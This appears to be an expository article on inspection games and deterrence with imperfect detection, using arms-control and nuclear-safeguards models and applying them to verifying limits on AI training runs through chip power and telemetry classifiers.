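# Inspection games and deterrence with imperfect detection of treaty violations

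## What an inspection game is

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which one party has agreed to a rule but may gain by secretly breaking it, and another party checks for violations with limited means and imperfect evidence. Game theorists first built such models in the 1960s for arms control and have since applied them to nuclear safeguards, tax audits, ticket checks on trains and pollution control. The same mathematics is now relevant to a problem in the governance of artificial intelligence.

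Suppose a group of states agrees to restrict large training runs, in which developers make new AI models, but to let everyone run existing models (inference). In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) asked how one government could verify that another's known data centres are not carrying out a training run above an agreed size. The same chips can be used for training and inference, so an inspector cannot determine which is taking place just by counting chips.

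Training and inference differ physically. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides a training step into three phases: a forward pass, in which data runs through the model and produces an output; a backward pass, which works out how each of the model's parameters should change; and an optimizer update, which makes the changes. Inference has only the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and those operations use energy. The optimizer update draws less power than the other phases and can show up as a brief dip. An inspector can look for these traces with a probe clamped around a chip's power cable, as Gargiulo and Kulp did, or in the chip's own readings of power, temperature and memory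 use, as Rahman and Tajdari did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this task workload classification, and a program that performs it is a workload classifier.

Gargiulo and Kulp report 97% accuracy on ordinary workloads, and Rahman and Tajdari report 98.2%. Both figures are averages over workloads that the researchers chose. Under an agreement, the party with something to hide chooses the workload and may know how the test works, so these averages are not enough to establish whether such a classifier could sustain an agreement. Suppose an operator has ten ways of training a model, and the classifier catches nine of them every time and the tenth half the time. The average detection rate is 95%, but the operator will use the tenth method, so the relevant rate is 50%.

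Someone who stays at home because rain is likely faces a problem of decision theory, since the weather does not respond to the choice. A driver who speeds while the police may be patrolling faces an opponent who also reasons. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1989) called treating the second problem like the first the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. An accuracy figure measured on a fixed set of workloads describes something like the weather, because those workloads do not respond to how they are inspected.

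### Players, errors and payoffs

An inspection game needs both a rule and someone who may break it strategically. The *inspector* checks compliance and decides whether to raise an alarm. The *inspectee* chooses whether to comply and, if not, how to violate the rule. Either may be a person, an organisation or a state. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) distinguish inspection games from quality control and search problems. In quality control, the inspector also looks for faults with an imperfect test, but no adversary is trying to get a faulty part accepted. In a search problem, such as a destroyer hunting a submarine, there is an adversary, but the submarine breaks no rule by hiding.

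The inspector can raise an alarm when the inspectee has complied, or fail to raise one when the inspectee has violated the treaty. The probability of an alarm given compliance is the *false-alarm probability*, α. The probability of no alarm given a violation is β, so the *detection probability* is 1−β. The inspector's two possible errors are those of a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the inspectee has complied.

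A single accuracy figure combines the detection and false-alarm probabilities. Rahman and Tajdari's 98.2% accuracy, for example, corresponds to a detection probability of 98.9% and a false-alarm probability of 3.1%. The combined figure can be very misleading. If 95% of workloads are inference, a program that labels everything as inference is 95% accurate but never catches a training run. There is also a trade-off between missed violations and false alarms. An inspector that raises an alarm at a lower level of suspicion catches more violations but also accuses more innocent parties.

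Whether a violation is worth attempting depends on how much the parties value each outcome. Game theorists express these values as *payoffs*, numbers that are higher for outcomes a party likes better. The inspectee's payoff is 0 if it complies and there is no alarm. It gains d if it commits a violation that goes undetected and loses b if the inspector catches the violation. If it complies but there is a false alarm, it loses f, which matters only when inspections can err.

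Each inspection costs the inspector k. The inspector loses c if a violation goes unnoticed. If it catches one, it loses a smaller amount, a, in addition to k. A caught violation still counts as a loss because, as von Stengel (2016) explains in *Recursive Inspection Games*, it means that the inspection regime has failed, so both parties would have preferred legal behaviour.

Kolokoltsov and Yang (2015) make a different choice in the small example that opens *Inspection games in a mean field setting*, where the inspector earns +1 for catching a violator and 0 for leaving a compliant inspectee alone. These payoffs might suit a ticket inspector paid from fines, but they fit a treaty poorly because they would mean that the inspecting state hopes for cheating.

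### Solving the simplest game

In the simplest version, each party chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, and an inspection always shows correctly whether the inspectee has violated the treaty (α = 0 and β = 0). The inspectee is uncertain only about whether an inspection will take place. The table gives the payoffs in symbols and then for the values d = 1, b = 4, k = 1, a = 2 and c = 12.

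| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | inspector −k, inspectee 0 (−1 and 0) | inspector −(k + a), inspectee −b (−3 and −4) |
| **Inspector does not inspect** | inspector 0, inspectee 0 (0 and 0) | inspector −c, inspectee d (−12 and 1) |

The usual solution concept is the *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither party could do better by changing only its own. No pair of definite choices in this table is an equilibrium, because one party would always do better by switching. If the inspector does not inspect, the inspectee does best to violate, but if the inspectee violates, the inspector does best to inspect. If the inspector inspects, the inspectee does best to comply, but if the inspectee complies, the inspector does best to save its money by not inspecting.

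The two parties can escape this circle if each uses a *mixed strategy*, which means choosing at random with set probabilities. Suppose the inspector inspects with probability p and the inspectee violates with probability q. A party will randomise between two options only if both are worth the same to it, since otherwise it would take the better one. This gives one equation for each party.

Complying is worth 0 to the inspectee. Violating is worth (1−p)d − pb, the gain weighted by the chance of no inspection less the penalty weighted by the chance of one. The two are equal when

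p = d/(b + d).

For the inspector, inspecting costs k for certain and a further a if there is a violation, so k + qa on average. Not inspecting costs qc. These are equal when

q = k/(c − a).

With the numbers in the table, the inspector checks with probability p = 1/(4 + 1) = 20% and the inspectee violates with probability q = 1/(12 − 2) = 10%. Substituting these payoffs into von Stengel's general formulas for games with this circular structure gives the same two expressions. The solution is unique if k is smaller than c − a. If an inspection costs more than the harm it can avert, the inspector never inspects and the inspectee always violates.

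The violation probability q can stand for the inspector's uncertainty about an inspectee whose exact motives it does not know, or for the share of violators in a large population, which is the natural reading for tax returns or speeding. Few people take q literally and believe that a government decides by lottery whether to break a treaty. The inspection probability p is easier to take literally, because unannounced inspections are useful only when the inspectee cannot foresee them.

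### Why a heavier penalty leaves the violation rate unchanged

Doubling the penalty from b = 4 to b = 8 leaves the violation probability at 10%, because b does not appear in the formula for q. The inspection probability falls from 20% to 1/9, about 11%.

If the inspection rate stayed at 20%, the heavier penalty would make violation unprofitable, and the inspectee would stop. But an inspector facing no violations has no reason to keep inspecting, so it cuts inspections until violation is once again just worth trying. The heavier penalty therefore reduces inspections without increasing compliance. The chance that a violation occurs and goes unnoticed even rises slightly, from 8% (10% times 80%) to 8.9%. The inspector loses exactly as much from missed violations as it saves on inspections, so its expected payoff stays at −1.2.

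The same holds for the temptation to cheat. If d doubles to 2 while b stays at 4, the inspector checks a third of the time and the violation probability is still 10%. Each party's probabilities depend only on the other party's payoffs, because in equilibrium they must keep the other party indifferent between its options. The violation rate therefore changes with the inspector's payoffs. If the cost of an inspection halves, violations fall to 5%. If a rises from 2 to 7, for example because catching an important ally is politically painful, violations rise to 20%.

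Tsebelis (1990) drew the conclusion for criminal justice, arguing that under a wide variety of conditions more severe penalties have no effect on crime at equilibrium. This contradicted both approaches he was criticising, one of which sought to reduce crime through better social conditions and the other through heavier punishment. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) accepted his case for using game theory instead of decision theory, but found that the result about payoffs holds in some games and fails in others. It might fail when the inspectee has several violations to choose from, since a penalty aimed at one of them may stop the inspectee from committing it at all. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, changed the order of moves so that the inspector commits first. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) approaches the same puzzle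 through evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population instead of assuming that everyone calculates an equilibrium.

The result is best read as a warning about the assumption that the inspector is free to relax whenever compliance looks good. An inspector that could commit to the 20% rate would get the full benefit of the heavier penalty. Experimenters have also tested in the laboratory whether real people follow the equilibrium.

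The assumption about k matters as much for AI chips. Rahman and Tajdari's readings come from counters already built into the chips, and polling them does not measurably slow the work. If k is close to zero, the formula k/(c − a) gives a violation rate close to zero, and the inspector has little reason not to check continuously. But this holds only if checks are infallible, as the simplest game assumes, and an operator who controls the software could forge or replay the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp's external probe is harder to fool but more expensive to run, because it needs physical access to the hardware and, they expect, continuous monitoring on site. Under continuous checking by either method, the inspectee knows it is being watched and can escape detection only if the inspector draws the wrong conclusion from what it observes.

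### From test bans to safeguards

The first models came out of the Cold War. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, considered an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or seismic events under a ban on nuclear tests. Dresher assumed that the inspected side may tamper with the collection being sampled, so ordinary sampling theory no longer applies. The test-ban case resembles the AI one because an earthquake and an underground explosion both shake the ground, but only the explosion is forbidden.

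Dresher's game was zero-sum, so one side's gain was the other's loss. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, dropped that restriction and introduced the now standard assumption that a caught violation hurts both sides. He also allowed the inspector to announce its mixed strategy in advance. The inspectee cannot do the same, because it has already promised to comply and can hardly threaten in public to break its word.

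Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, divide the history of this research into three phases. From about 1961 to 1968, researchers concentrated on a test ban and paid more attention to the game than to measurement error. The second phase began with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968. Its inspectors rely on material accountancy, comparing the nuclear material recorded in a plant's books with what they can measure. Because measurements of uranium and plutonium are never exact, a small discrepancy may be due to theft or measurement error, so theorists had to build statistical decision theory into their games. The third phase, after 1985, brought treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, along with what many saw as failures of the non-proliferation system in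 Iraq and North Korea. Researchers turned to the connection between the technical and political sides of verification.

By 2002, when Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir published a second survey of the field, *Inspection games*, its applications included accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. They present the general problem as a statistical test in which one of the parties can manipulate the data. How much of the solution is statistical depends on the inspector's aim, as the economist Akira Okada explains in the foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's book. If the inspector takes the violation for granted and wants only to find it as quickly as possible, the best strategies in the book's zero-sum models depend only on technical quantities such as the detection probability. If the aim is to deter the violation, the model must also include the political stakes as payoffs.

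## How much detection deters a violation

If the inspector checks all the time but can misread the evidence, the inspectee has to weigh the chance of an alarm instead of the chance of an inspection. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) worked out when a violation stops being worth that risk.

In their model, the inspector takes a noisy measurement at each of several stages, for example of the nuclear material in a plant, and decides after each one whether to raise an alarm. The inspectee knows beforehand which readings will trigger an alarm. It decides whether to comply and, if not, how to spread the violation over the stages. In the simplest version, the payoffs don't depend on when the alarm comes or how the inspectee spreads the violation. Only two probabilities then matter to the inspectee: the chance α of an alarm at some stage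 if it complies, and the chance β of no alarm if it violates.

Both probabilities are for the whole period, not a single measurement, and the difference is large for false alarms. If a monthly test has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a compliant party, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 11.4%.

### From payoffs to a required detection probability

An inspectee that complies loses f if there is a false alarm and otherwise gets 0, so its expected payoff is

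−fα.

An inspectee that violates loses b with probability 1−β and gains d with probability β, so its expected payoff is

−b(1−β) + dβ.

Complying pays at least as well as violating when

−fα ≥ −b(1−β) + dβ.

Since dβ equals d − d(1−β), the right-hand side is the same as d − (b + d)(1−β). Rearranging and dividing by b + d gives the deterrence condition:

1−β ≥ (d + fα)/(b + d).

At exact equality the inspectee is indifferent, and the condition counts on it to comply.

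Without false alarms, the right-hand side is d/(b + d), the same as the inspection probability in the simplest game. Because the inspectee cares only about its chance of getting caught, an infallible inspector that is present a fifth of the time deters it as well as one that is always present but detects only a fifth of violations.

Suppose the gain is small compared with the penalty, with d = 1, b = 4 and f = 1. Without false alarms, a detection probability of 1/5, or 20%, is enough. If α is 5%, complying is worth −0.05 instead of 0, and the required probability rises to 1.05/5, or 21%. If the gain is large instead, with d = 4, b = 1 and f = 0.5, the required probability is 80% without false alarms and 4.025/5, or 80.5%, when α is 5%. In these examples the stakes matter far more than a modest rate of false alarms, since exchanging the gain and the penalty moves the requirement by 60 percentage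 points and the false alarms raise it by at most one.

### Why false alarms weaken deterrence

An alarm deters violations only if it is more likely, or more damaging, for a violator than for a party that complies. False alarms lower the payoff from complying, so they raise the detection probability needed for deterrence. Each additional percentage point in the false alarm probability raises it by f/(b + d) percentage points, which is 0.2 in the first example above and 0.1 in the second.

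Economists make the same argument about courts. *Better that X guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer* describes standard models in which acquitting the guilty makes crime more attractive, but so does convicting the innocent, because it reduces the benefit of staying honest. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) report in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* that the standard theory predicts the two errors reduce deterrence equally. In the notation used here, that is true when f = b + d, which describes a thief who keeps the loot even after a conviction and a court that imposes the same sentence on the innocent and the guilty. Each percentage point of false convictions then requires one more percentage point of detection. With d = 1 and b = 4, a 5% false-alarm probability would raise the required detection probability from 20% to 25%, instead of the 21% found for f = 1.

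Rizzolli and Stanca add that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence more than wrongful acquittals do if people are averse to risk or losses. In an inspection game, a larger f could represent this aversion. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* also cites a result by Fon and Schaefer (2007) that making the state liable for wrongful convictions can offset part of their effect on deterrence. A treaty that compensated falsely accused parties would similarly lower f.

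Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objected that the standard view confuses two kinds of mistake. A court may be wrong about whether an act was criminal, or about who committed a crime. Someone who commits a burglary can still be convicted of somebody else's burglary. This risk lowers the payoff from committing a crime as well as the payoff from obeying the law, so it need not make crime more attractive. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2009) criticised this argument.

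Something similar can happen under a treaty when the inspectee has many sites. Suppose an operator runs ten data centres and considers secret training in one of them. If each false alarm is a separate incident and the losses add up, the expected loss from false alarms at the other nine is the same whether or not the operator cheats, so only the false-alarm probability at the tenth site belongs in the deterrence condition. False alarms at the other sites still do harm and may make states unwilling to join the treaty, but they do not increase a member's incentive to cheat.

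### How the gain and the penalty change the requirement

Only the ratios between the payoffs matter, because multiplying d, b and f by the same number leaves the condition unchanged. Without false alarms, the required detection probability depends only on the ratio of the gain to the penalty, so doubling the penalty has the same effect as halving the gain. If the gain equals the penalty, the inspector needs a detection probability of 50%. If the gain is four times the penalty, the inspector needs 80%; at nine times, 90%; and at 99 times, 99%.

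Heavier penalties reduce how much detection the inspector needs to deter a violation. They also deter violations here, unlike in the simplest game, because the test does not change when the penalty rises.

A heavier penalty helps less if it follows automatically from an alarm, because raising b then also raises f. Suppose that d = 1, α = 5% and the innocent lose as much as the guilty. The required detection probability is 24% when b and f are both 4, 9.75% when both are 19, and 5.95% when both are 99. It stays above 5% however severe the penalty, so the inspector must always be more likely to accuse a violator than a compliant party.

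The gain d also depends on the treaty and how the parties verify it. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, modelled a state that wants more weapons than a treaty permits. Each additional weapon is worth less to the state than the last, and hiding a weapon costs more than building one openly. For example, the state may have to spread production over a wide area to avoid a concentration of activity that satellites could detect. Such costs reduce the gain even from an undetected violation. If they are high enough, the state will build fewer illegal weapons or none. Weissenberger (1992), in *Deterrence and the design of treaty verification systems*, used a deterrence model to choose a treaty's limits together with the means of verifying them.

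All this makes it hard to justify one detection target for every country. Avenhaus and Krieger describe a dispute over this at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material. Administrators at the agency wanted to use a single detection probability even though states have different incentives, and the statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". Setting a detection probability for a state amounts to making an assumption about its gains and losses, so no single probability can suit every state. A uniform target of 50%, for instance, would deter a state whose gain equals its penalty but not one whose gain is four times its penalty.

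Estimating the payoffs is difficult too. Avenhaus and Okada concede that in many practical cases nobody can give even a range for them. It is then more useful to turn the condition round and ask which violators a given test would deter. Solving for the gain gives

d ≤ (b(1−β) − fα)/β.

If a test detects 95% of violations and has a false-alarm probability of 5%, with b = 1 and f = 0.5, it deters any inspectee whose gain is at most 18.5 times the penalty. Raising the detection probability to 99% raises that limit to 96.5 times. Even if a government cannot put a number on a rival's ratio of gain to penalty, it may be able to judge whether the ratio is likely to exceed such a limit.

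### The deterrence region

*Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) shows the same comparison in a diagram. Its example is a treaty that limits the yield of underground nuclear tests, which the inspecting state measures with a seismic instrument. If the measured yield exceeds a chosen threshold, the inspecting state challenges the other side; otherwise it accepts the test as legal.

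Weissenberger drew a square with the detection probability, 1−β, on the horizontal axis and the probability of correctly accepting a compliant party, 1−α, on the vertical axis. A perfect verification system lies in the top right corner. A straight line separates the combinations that deter the inspectee from those that do not, and the *deterrence region* is the area between that line and the top right corner.

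The line starts on the top edge, where there are no false alarms, at a detection probability of d/(b + d). It slopes downwards to the right because better detection can make up for more false alarms. It ends on the right-hand edge, where detection is perfect, at α = b/f. If the innocent lose more from an alarm than the guilty do, b/f is less than 1 and is the highest false-alarm probability at which deterrence is possible.

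With d = 4, b = 1 and f = 2, the line starts at 80% detection on the top edge and reaches the right-hand edge at a false-alarm probability of 50%. At that point, an inspectee that complies expects to lose 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as a violator that is certain to be caught. If false alarms were any more likely, the inspectee would do better to violate, even if it were certain to be caught.

The table compares this case with the two earlier examples.

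| Payoffs | Required detection at α = 0 | At α = 5% | At α = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1, b = 4, f = 1 | 20% | 21% | 30% |
| d = 4, b = 1, f = 0.5 | 80% | 80.5% | 85% |
| d = 4, b = 1, f = 2 | 80% | 82% | 100% |

A point's distance from the line measures how strongly it deters. Weissenberger defined deterrence as the expected payoff from complying minus the expected payoff from violating, and noted that this difference is also the smallest bribe that could persuade the inspectee to violate. With d = 4, b = 1, f = 2, a detection probability of 90% and a false-alarm probability of 10%, the difference is 4.5 − 4 − 0.2 = 0.3.

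Some margin is prudent because, in the model, the inspectee complies with certainty on one side of the line and violates with certainty on the other. Weissenberger pointed out that a small error in setting the threshold can therefore leave the inspector much worse off. A small error in estimating the payoffs can have the same effect.

### Whether a false accusation is worse than getting caught

Weissenberger assumed that f is larger than b, meaning that a falsely accused party fares worse than a caught violator. Avenhaus and Okada assumed the opposite. Lippitz and Strait used the same ordering as Weissenberger but thought that reversing it would not affect their main results. The inequality for deterrence is the same under either ordering, but the ordering determines whether there is an upper limit on false alarms and, as shown below, whether an alarm raised at random can deter anyone.

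Weissenberger chose his ordering because a violator may keep some of the value of its violation after a challenge, while a falsely accused party suffers the response without having gained anything. A state that has carried out an illegal nuclear test keeps the data. An AI developer might keep a partly trained model if an inspector interrupts its forbidden training run.

Suppose the inspector responds to every alarm in the same way, and the accused loses s as a result. An innocent party then loses f = s. A violator also loses s but keeps something worth r, so its net loss is b = s − r. Therefore f = b + r, which is larger than b whenever the violator keeps anything. The thief who keeps all the loot is the extreme case, with r = d.

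An inspector cannot tell from an alarm alone whether the accused is guilty, so a penalty that depends only on the alarm falls equally on the innocent and the guilty. For f to be smaller than b, something must usually happen after the alarm to distinguish them. The exception is a violation that costs so much to mount that interrupting it leaves the violator worse off even before any penalty, which makes r negative.

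Avenhaus and Krieger explicitly assume that a false alarm "is resolved unambiguously" with a fixed loss to each side, and that the game then continues. This is plausible if the inspector can return to the site and measure the material again, and if governments wait for the result before they respond. It is less plausible if an alarm leads straight to sanctions, or if the accused state would have to reveal military or commercial secrets to clear itself.

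Suppose, for example, that d = 4, b = 1 and the loss from an accusation that is never cleared up is 2. A follow-up inspection that clears nine out of ten innocent parties, with negligible loss to them, reduces their expected loss from an alarm to 0.2. The detection probability required for deterrence at α = 50% then falls from 100% to 82%.

But a follow-up may also clear a state that has violated the treaty. Lippitz and Strait examined short-notice inspections of suspect sites, which the United States wanted as part of a treaty on strategic weapons. The inspecting state would first rely on satellites and electronic eavesdropping. Without site inspections, the state in their model responds only if these sources reveal a forbidden item such as a missile, because evidence of related equipment is too ambiguous. With site inspections, even ambiguous evidence can prompt a visit, which may uncover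 a violation that the satellites missed.

The violator can respond to a site inspection by refusing access, moving the weapons or concealing them. If inspectors find nothing, the inspecting state will struggle to justify an accusation, even though its satellites had correctly identified a missile. Lippitz and Strait concluded that site inspections help deterrence by reducing false accusations, while their effect on the detection of real violations depends on how often the violator can defeat them.

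In the numerical example, suppose the first alarm catches 95% of violations and has a false-alarm probability of 10%. Without a follow-up, deterrence requires a detection probability of 84%, so the inspectee complies. A follow-up intended to protect the innocent lowers the requirement to 80.4%. If violators can fool the follow-up one time in five, however, the probability of catching them falls to 76%, which is too low to deter cheating.

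### No penalty, no evidence and unlimited gain

If a caught violator loses nothing compared with complying, b = 0 and the condition becomes

1−β ≥ 1 + fα/d.

A violator that only has to stop when caught loses nothing by trying, so detection alone does not deter it. If false alarms do not harm the inspectee, deterrence requires perfect detection, and even then the inspectee is only indifferent between violating and complying, but no test is good enough if false alarms do any harm.

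Now suppose that the evidence is worthless, so that the inspector is as likely to accuse the innocent as the guilty. Then 1−β = α, and the deterrence condition can be rewritten as

α(b + d − f) ≥ d.

If f is at least as large as b, the condition fails for every α below 100%. Weissenberger therefore found that an uninformative test never deters an inspectee with the payoffs he assumed. If f is smaller than b, the condition holds when α is at least d/(b + d − f). With d = 1, b = 4 and f = 1, an inspector with no evidence could deter violations by raising alarms at random 25% of the time.

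When alarms are random, deterrence comes entirely from the follow-up investigation. A random alarm is a random decision to investigate, and if being investigated doesn't lower a compliant party's payoff, the required alarm rate is d/(b + d), as in the simplest game. Random alarms are therefore a baseline for judging any classifier. With these payoffs, a classifier with 21% detection and 5% false alarms also deters, but it leads to an investigation of a compliant party 5% of the time, compared with 25% for random alarms.

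As the gain from an undetected violation grows, the required detection probability approaches 100%. Any test that sometimes misses a violation will therefore fail to deter an inspectee that values success enough, such as a government that believes its survival depends on a weapon. A better test or a heavier penalty can still help if getting caught would leave that government worse off than complying. If it would rather violate and get caught than comply, b is negative and no detection probability will deter it.

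## How the violator's choice of method sets the detection probability

The probability β of missing a violation depends on how the inspectee carries it out, although β appears in the deterrence condition as a single number. A plant operator who wants 8 kg of plutonium can take it all in one month or remove a little every month, and a test that catches the single large removal may well miss the series of small ones. A violator who understands the test will pick the method most likely to escape it, so the deterrence condition should use the largest β the inspectee can achieve.

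The inspector can respond by changing the test. In the example of the operator with ten ways of training a model, the classifier always catches nine of them and catches the tenth half the time. Suppose the inspector can retune the classifier to catch the tenth method 70% of the time, but it then catches each of the others only 80% of the time. Average detection across the ten methods falls from 95% to 79%. The operator would still choose the tenth method, however, so the probability of detecting the violation rises from 50% to 70%.

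To state this generally, write β(δ, m) for the probability that test δ misses a violation when the inspectee follows plan m. Among all tests with false-alarm probability α, the inspector wants the one whose worst case is least bad:

β(α) = min over tests δ of [max over plans m of β(δ, m)].

Avenhaus and Okada use this β(α) in their version of the deterrence condition. The maximum covers every method available to the inspectee, including any the inspector has not thought of, so calculating it from an incomplete list can make the test look better than it is, but not worse.

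### Separating the test from the stakes

*Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) splits the inspector's problem into two smaller games, so the inspector does not have to choose the test, set the false-alarm probability and guess the other side's motives all at once.

A false alarm or a caught violation hurts both sides, so the full game is not zero-sum. But once the inspectee has decided to violate and the inspector has settled on α, the violator wants β as high as possible and the inspector wants it as low as possible. The violator's expected payoff is −b + (b + d)β, which rises with β whatever the values of b and d. The inspector loses a if it catches the violation and c if it misses it, so its expected loss is a + (c − a)β, which also rises with β as long as a miss is worse than a catch.

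The first game is therefore zero-sum. The inspector picks a test with a false-alarm probability of at most α, the inspectee picks a plan, and the inspector's payoff is the detection probability. The solution is a *saddle point*, a test and a plan such that the inspector can't raise the detection probability by switching to another permitted test and the inspectee can't lower it by switching to another plan. The detection probability at the saddle point is 1−β(α), and solving the game for every α gives the detection curve.

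In the second game, the inspector picks α and the inspectee decides whether to violate. Gains and penalties affect only this game, so engineers can calculate the curve without assuming anything about a state's motives.

The split works only if every plan brings the violator the same gain and the same penalty. Suppose the penalty is b = 1 and the inspectee can choose between two plans. The fast plan is worth 4 and the inspector misses it 20% of the time, while the slow plan is worth 1 and the inspector misses it 40% of the time. The expected payoff is −1 + 5 × 0.2 = 0 for the fast plan and −1 + 2 × 0.4 = −0.2 for the slow one. The inspectee therefore prefers the plan that is easier to detect, so an inspector who looked only at detection probabilities would prepare for the wrong plan.

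### A diversion spread over eight months

Nuclear material accountancy illustrates the first game. For each period, the inspector adds the net flow of material into the plant to the opening stock, then subtracts the closing stock. The result is the *material unaccounted for*.

Suppose a plant calculates a material balance every month for eight months. The measurement errors are random, independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 kg for each stock measurement and 1 kg for each month's flow measurement. A monthly balance contains two stock measurements and one flow measurement, so its variance is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 and its standard deviation is 3 kg.

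The inspector can also add up all eight balances. Each month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock, so the seven stock measurements in the middle cancel. The total contains only the first opening stock, the last closing stock and eight flows. Its variance is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16, so its standard deviation is σ = 4 kg, only a little more than for a single month.

The operator wants to divert a total of μ = 8 kg. The table compares three tests, each with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole eight months.

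| Test | All 8 kg in month 1 | All 8 kg in month 8 | 1 kg every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible test for a diversion in month 1 | 93% | 6% | 25% |
| Separate test of each month's balance | 57–61% | 57–61% | at most 12% |
| Test of the cumulative balance | 64% | 64% | 64% |

The first test works very well if the inspector has guessed the plan correctly, but it is nearly useless if the operator waits until the last month. The separate monthly tests raise an alarm when any one balance exceeds 7.5 kg. The inspector has to set that limit high because eight tests give eight chances of a false alarm, and a loss of 1 kg a month is too small to distinguish from measurement error. The cumulative test raises an alarm when the total exceeds 6.6 kg. It never performs as well as the first test does when the inspector guesses correctly, but the operator cannot reduce its detection probability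 below 64% by changing the schedule.

### Why the cumulative test is optimal

The table shows only that the cumulative test beats two others. To show that no test has a better worst case, Avenhaus and Zamir use the *Neyman-Pearson lemma*, a basic statistical result about tests against one known alternative. The inspector calculates how likely the readings would be under the suspected plan and under compliance, and raises an alarm when the ratio of the first to the second is high enough. According to the lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm probability detects that plan more often.

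Choosing a test is difficult because the operator has many possible plans, and each has its own best test. The solution is to find a plan whose best test gives the operator no reason to switch plans.

The cumulative test meets half of this requirement straight away. The total missing is 8 kg whatever the schedule, so every schedule has the same chance of escaping and the operator gains nothing by changing it. For the other half, there must be a schedule against which the cumulative test is the best one available. With normal errors, the lemma's test is a weighted sum of the monthly balances, and the weights are all equal if the amount taken in month i is

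m_i = μ × cov(X_i, X_1 + … + X_8)/σ²,

where X_i is the balance for month i and cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two errors move together. Neighbouring balances have a covariance of −4, because the same error in a shared stock measurement raises one balance and lowers the other. In the first and last months, the covariance with the total is 9 − 4 = 5. In each of the other six it is 9 − 4 − 4 = 1. The operator's best schedule is therefore 2.5 kg in the first month, 0.5 kg in each of the next six and 2.5 kg in the last.

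The measurement errors explain this schedule. An error in one of the middle stock measurements appears in two balances with opposite signs, so an inspector can partly recognise it by comparing neighbouring months. Errors in the first and last stock measurements each appear in only one balance, so the operator hides more of the diversion behind them.

Against this schedule, no test with a 5% false-alarm probability can do better than 64%, so no test can guarantee more than 64% against all schedules. The cumulative test does guarantee 64%. It follows that the worst-case detection probability for any α is

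1−β(α) = Φ(μ/σ − U(1−α)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and U is its inverse, so that U(0.95) = 1.645. In the example, Φ(2 − 1.645) = Φ(0.355) = 64%. Everything about the plant and the diversion comes down to one ratio, μ/σ, the size of the diversion relative to the error in the cumulative balance.

Avenhaus and Zamir point out that the test therefore ignores the intermediate stocks, so an inspector who measured the stock only at the beginning and the end would do just as well. This result assumes that nobody cares when the alarm comes. If early detection has a value, the inspector may raise an alarm before the end and give earlier balances less weight in the final test.

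The result also assumes that the operator fixes a schedule at the outset and does not change it in response to the readings, that diverting less than μ is worthless and diverting more brings no further benefit, and that both sides know the size of the errors and how they are correlated. The best schedule must also be physically possible. If one balance is far more precise than the next and their errors are strongly negatively correlated, the formula for m_i can require the operator to put material back into the plant. For this case, Avenhaus and Zamir found another equilibrium in their two-period model. The operator diverts the whole amount in the period with the poorer measurements, and the inspector's best test gives the precise balance more weight than the imprecise one.

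### Choosing the alarm threshold

The second game starts from the detection curve. The inspector moves along this curve by changing the alarm threshold. At α = 0, the inspector never raises an alarm and so catches nobody. As α rises from zero, the probability of detection rises steeply at first, while the probability needed for deterrence rises slowly.

In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) draws both lines in one diagram and marks α₀, the false-alarm probability at which they meet. If f is smaller than b, an inspectee that knows the threshold violates when α is below α₀ and complies when it is above. The inspector's best choice is α₀, since a lower value leads to a violation and a higher one adds false alarms without preventing any more violations. The payoffs and the measurement errors therefore determine the false-alarm probability, and there is no reason to expect a round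 number such as 5%.

Suppose that b = d = 1 and f = 0.5. Deterrence requires a detection probability of (1 + 0.5α)/2, so the inspector needs the smallest α for which

Φ(μ/σ − U(1−α)) ≥ 0.5 + 0.25α.

This has no neat algebraic solution, but it is easy to approximate. Without the term 0.25α, detection would have to be at least 50%, so U(1−α) could be no larger than μ/σ. If μ/σ = 2, this limit puts the alarm threshold at two standard deviations and α at 2.28%. The term 0.25α raises the required detection probability slightly above 50%, so the threshold must be slightly lower. At α = 2.3%, U(1−α) is 1.995 and detection is Φ(0.005) = 50.2%, just short of the required 50.6%. At α = 2.4%, U(1−α) is 1.977 and detection is Φ(0.023) = 50.9%, which is enough. The lowest false-alarm probability that deters is therefore about 2.4%, which puts the alarm threshold in the eight-month example at about 7.9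 kg.

If the measurements are half as precise, so that μ/σ = 1, the same first step gives α = 15.9%, but the correction is larger. At α = 18%, the detection probability is Φ(1 − 0.915) = 53.4%, below the required 54.5%. At α = 19%, it is Φ(1 − 0.878) = 54.9%, just above the required 54.8%. The inspector therefore has to accept a false alarm in about 19% of the periods in which the operator complies.

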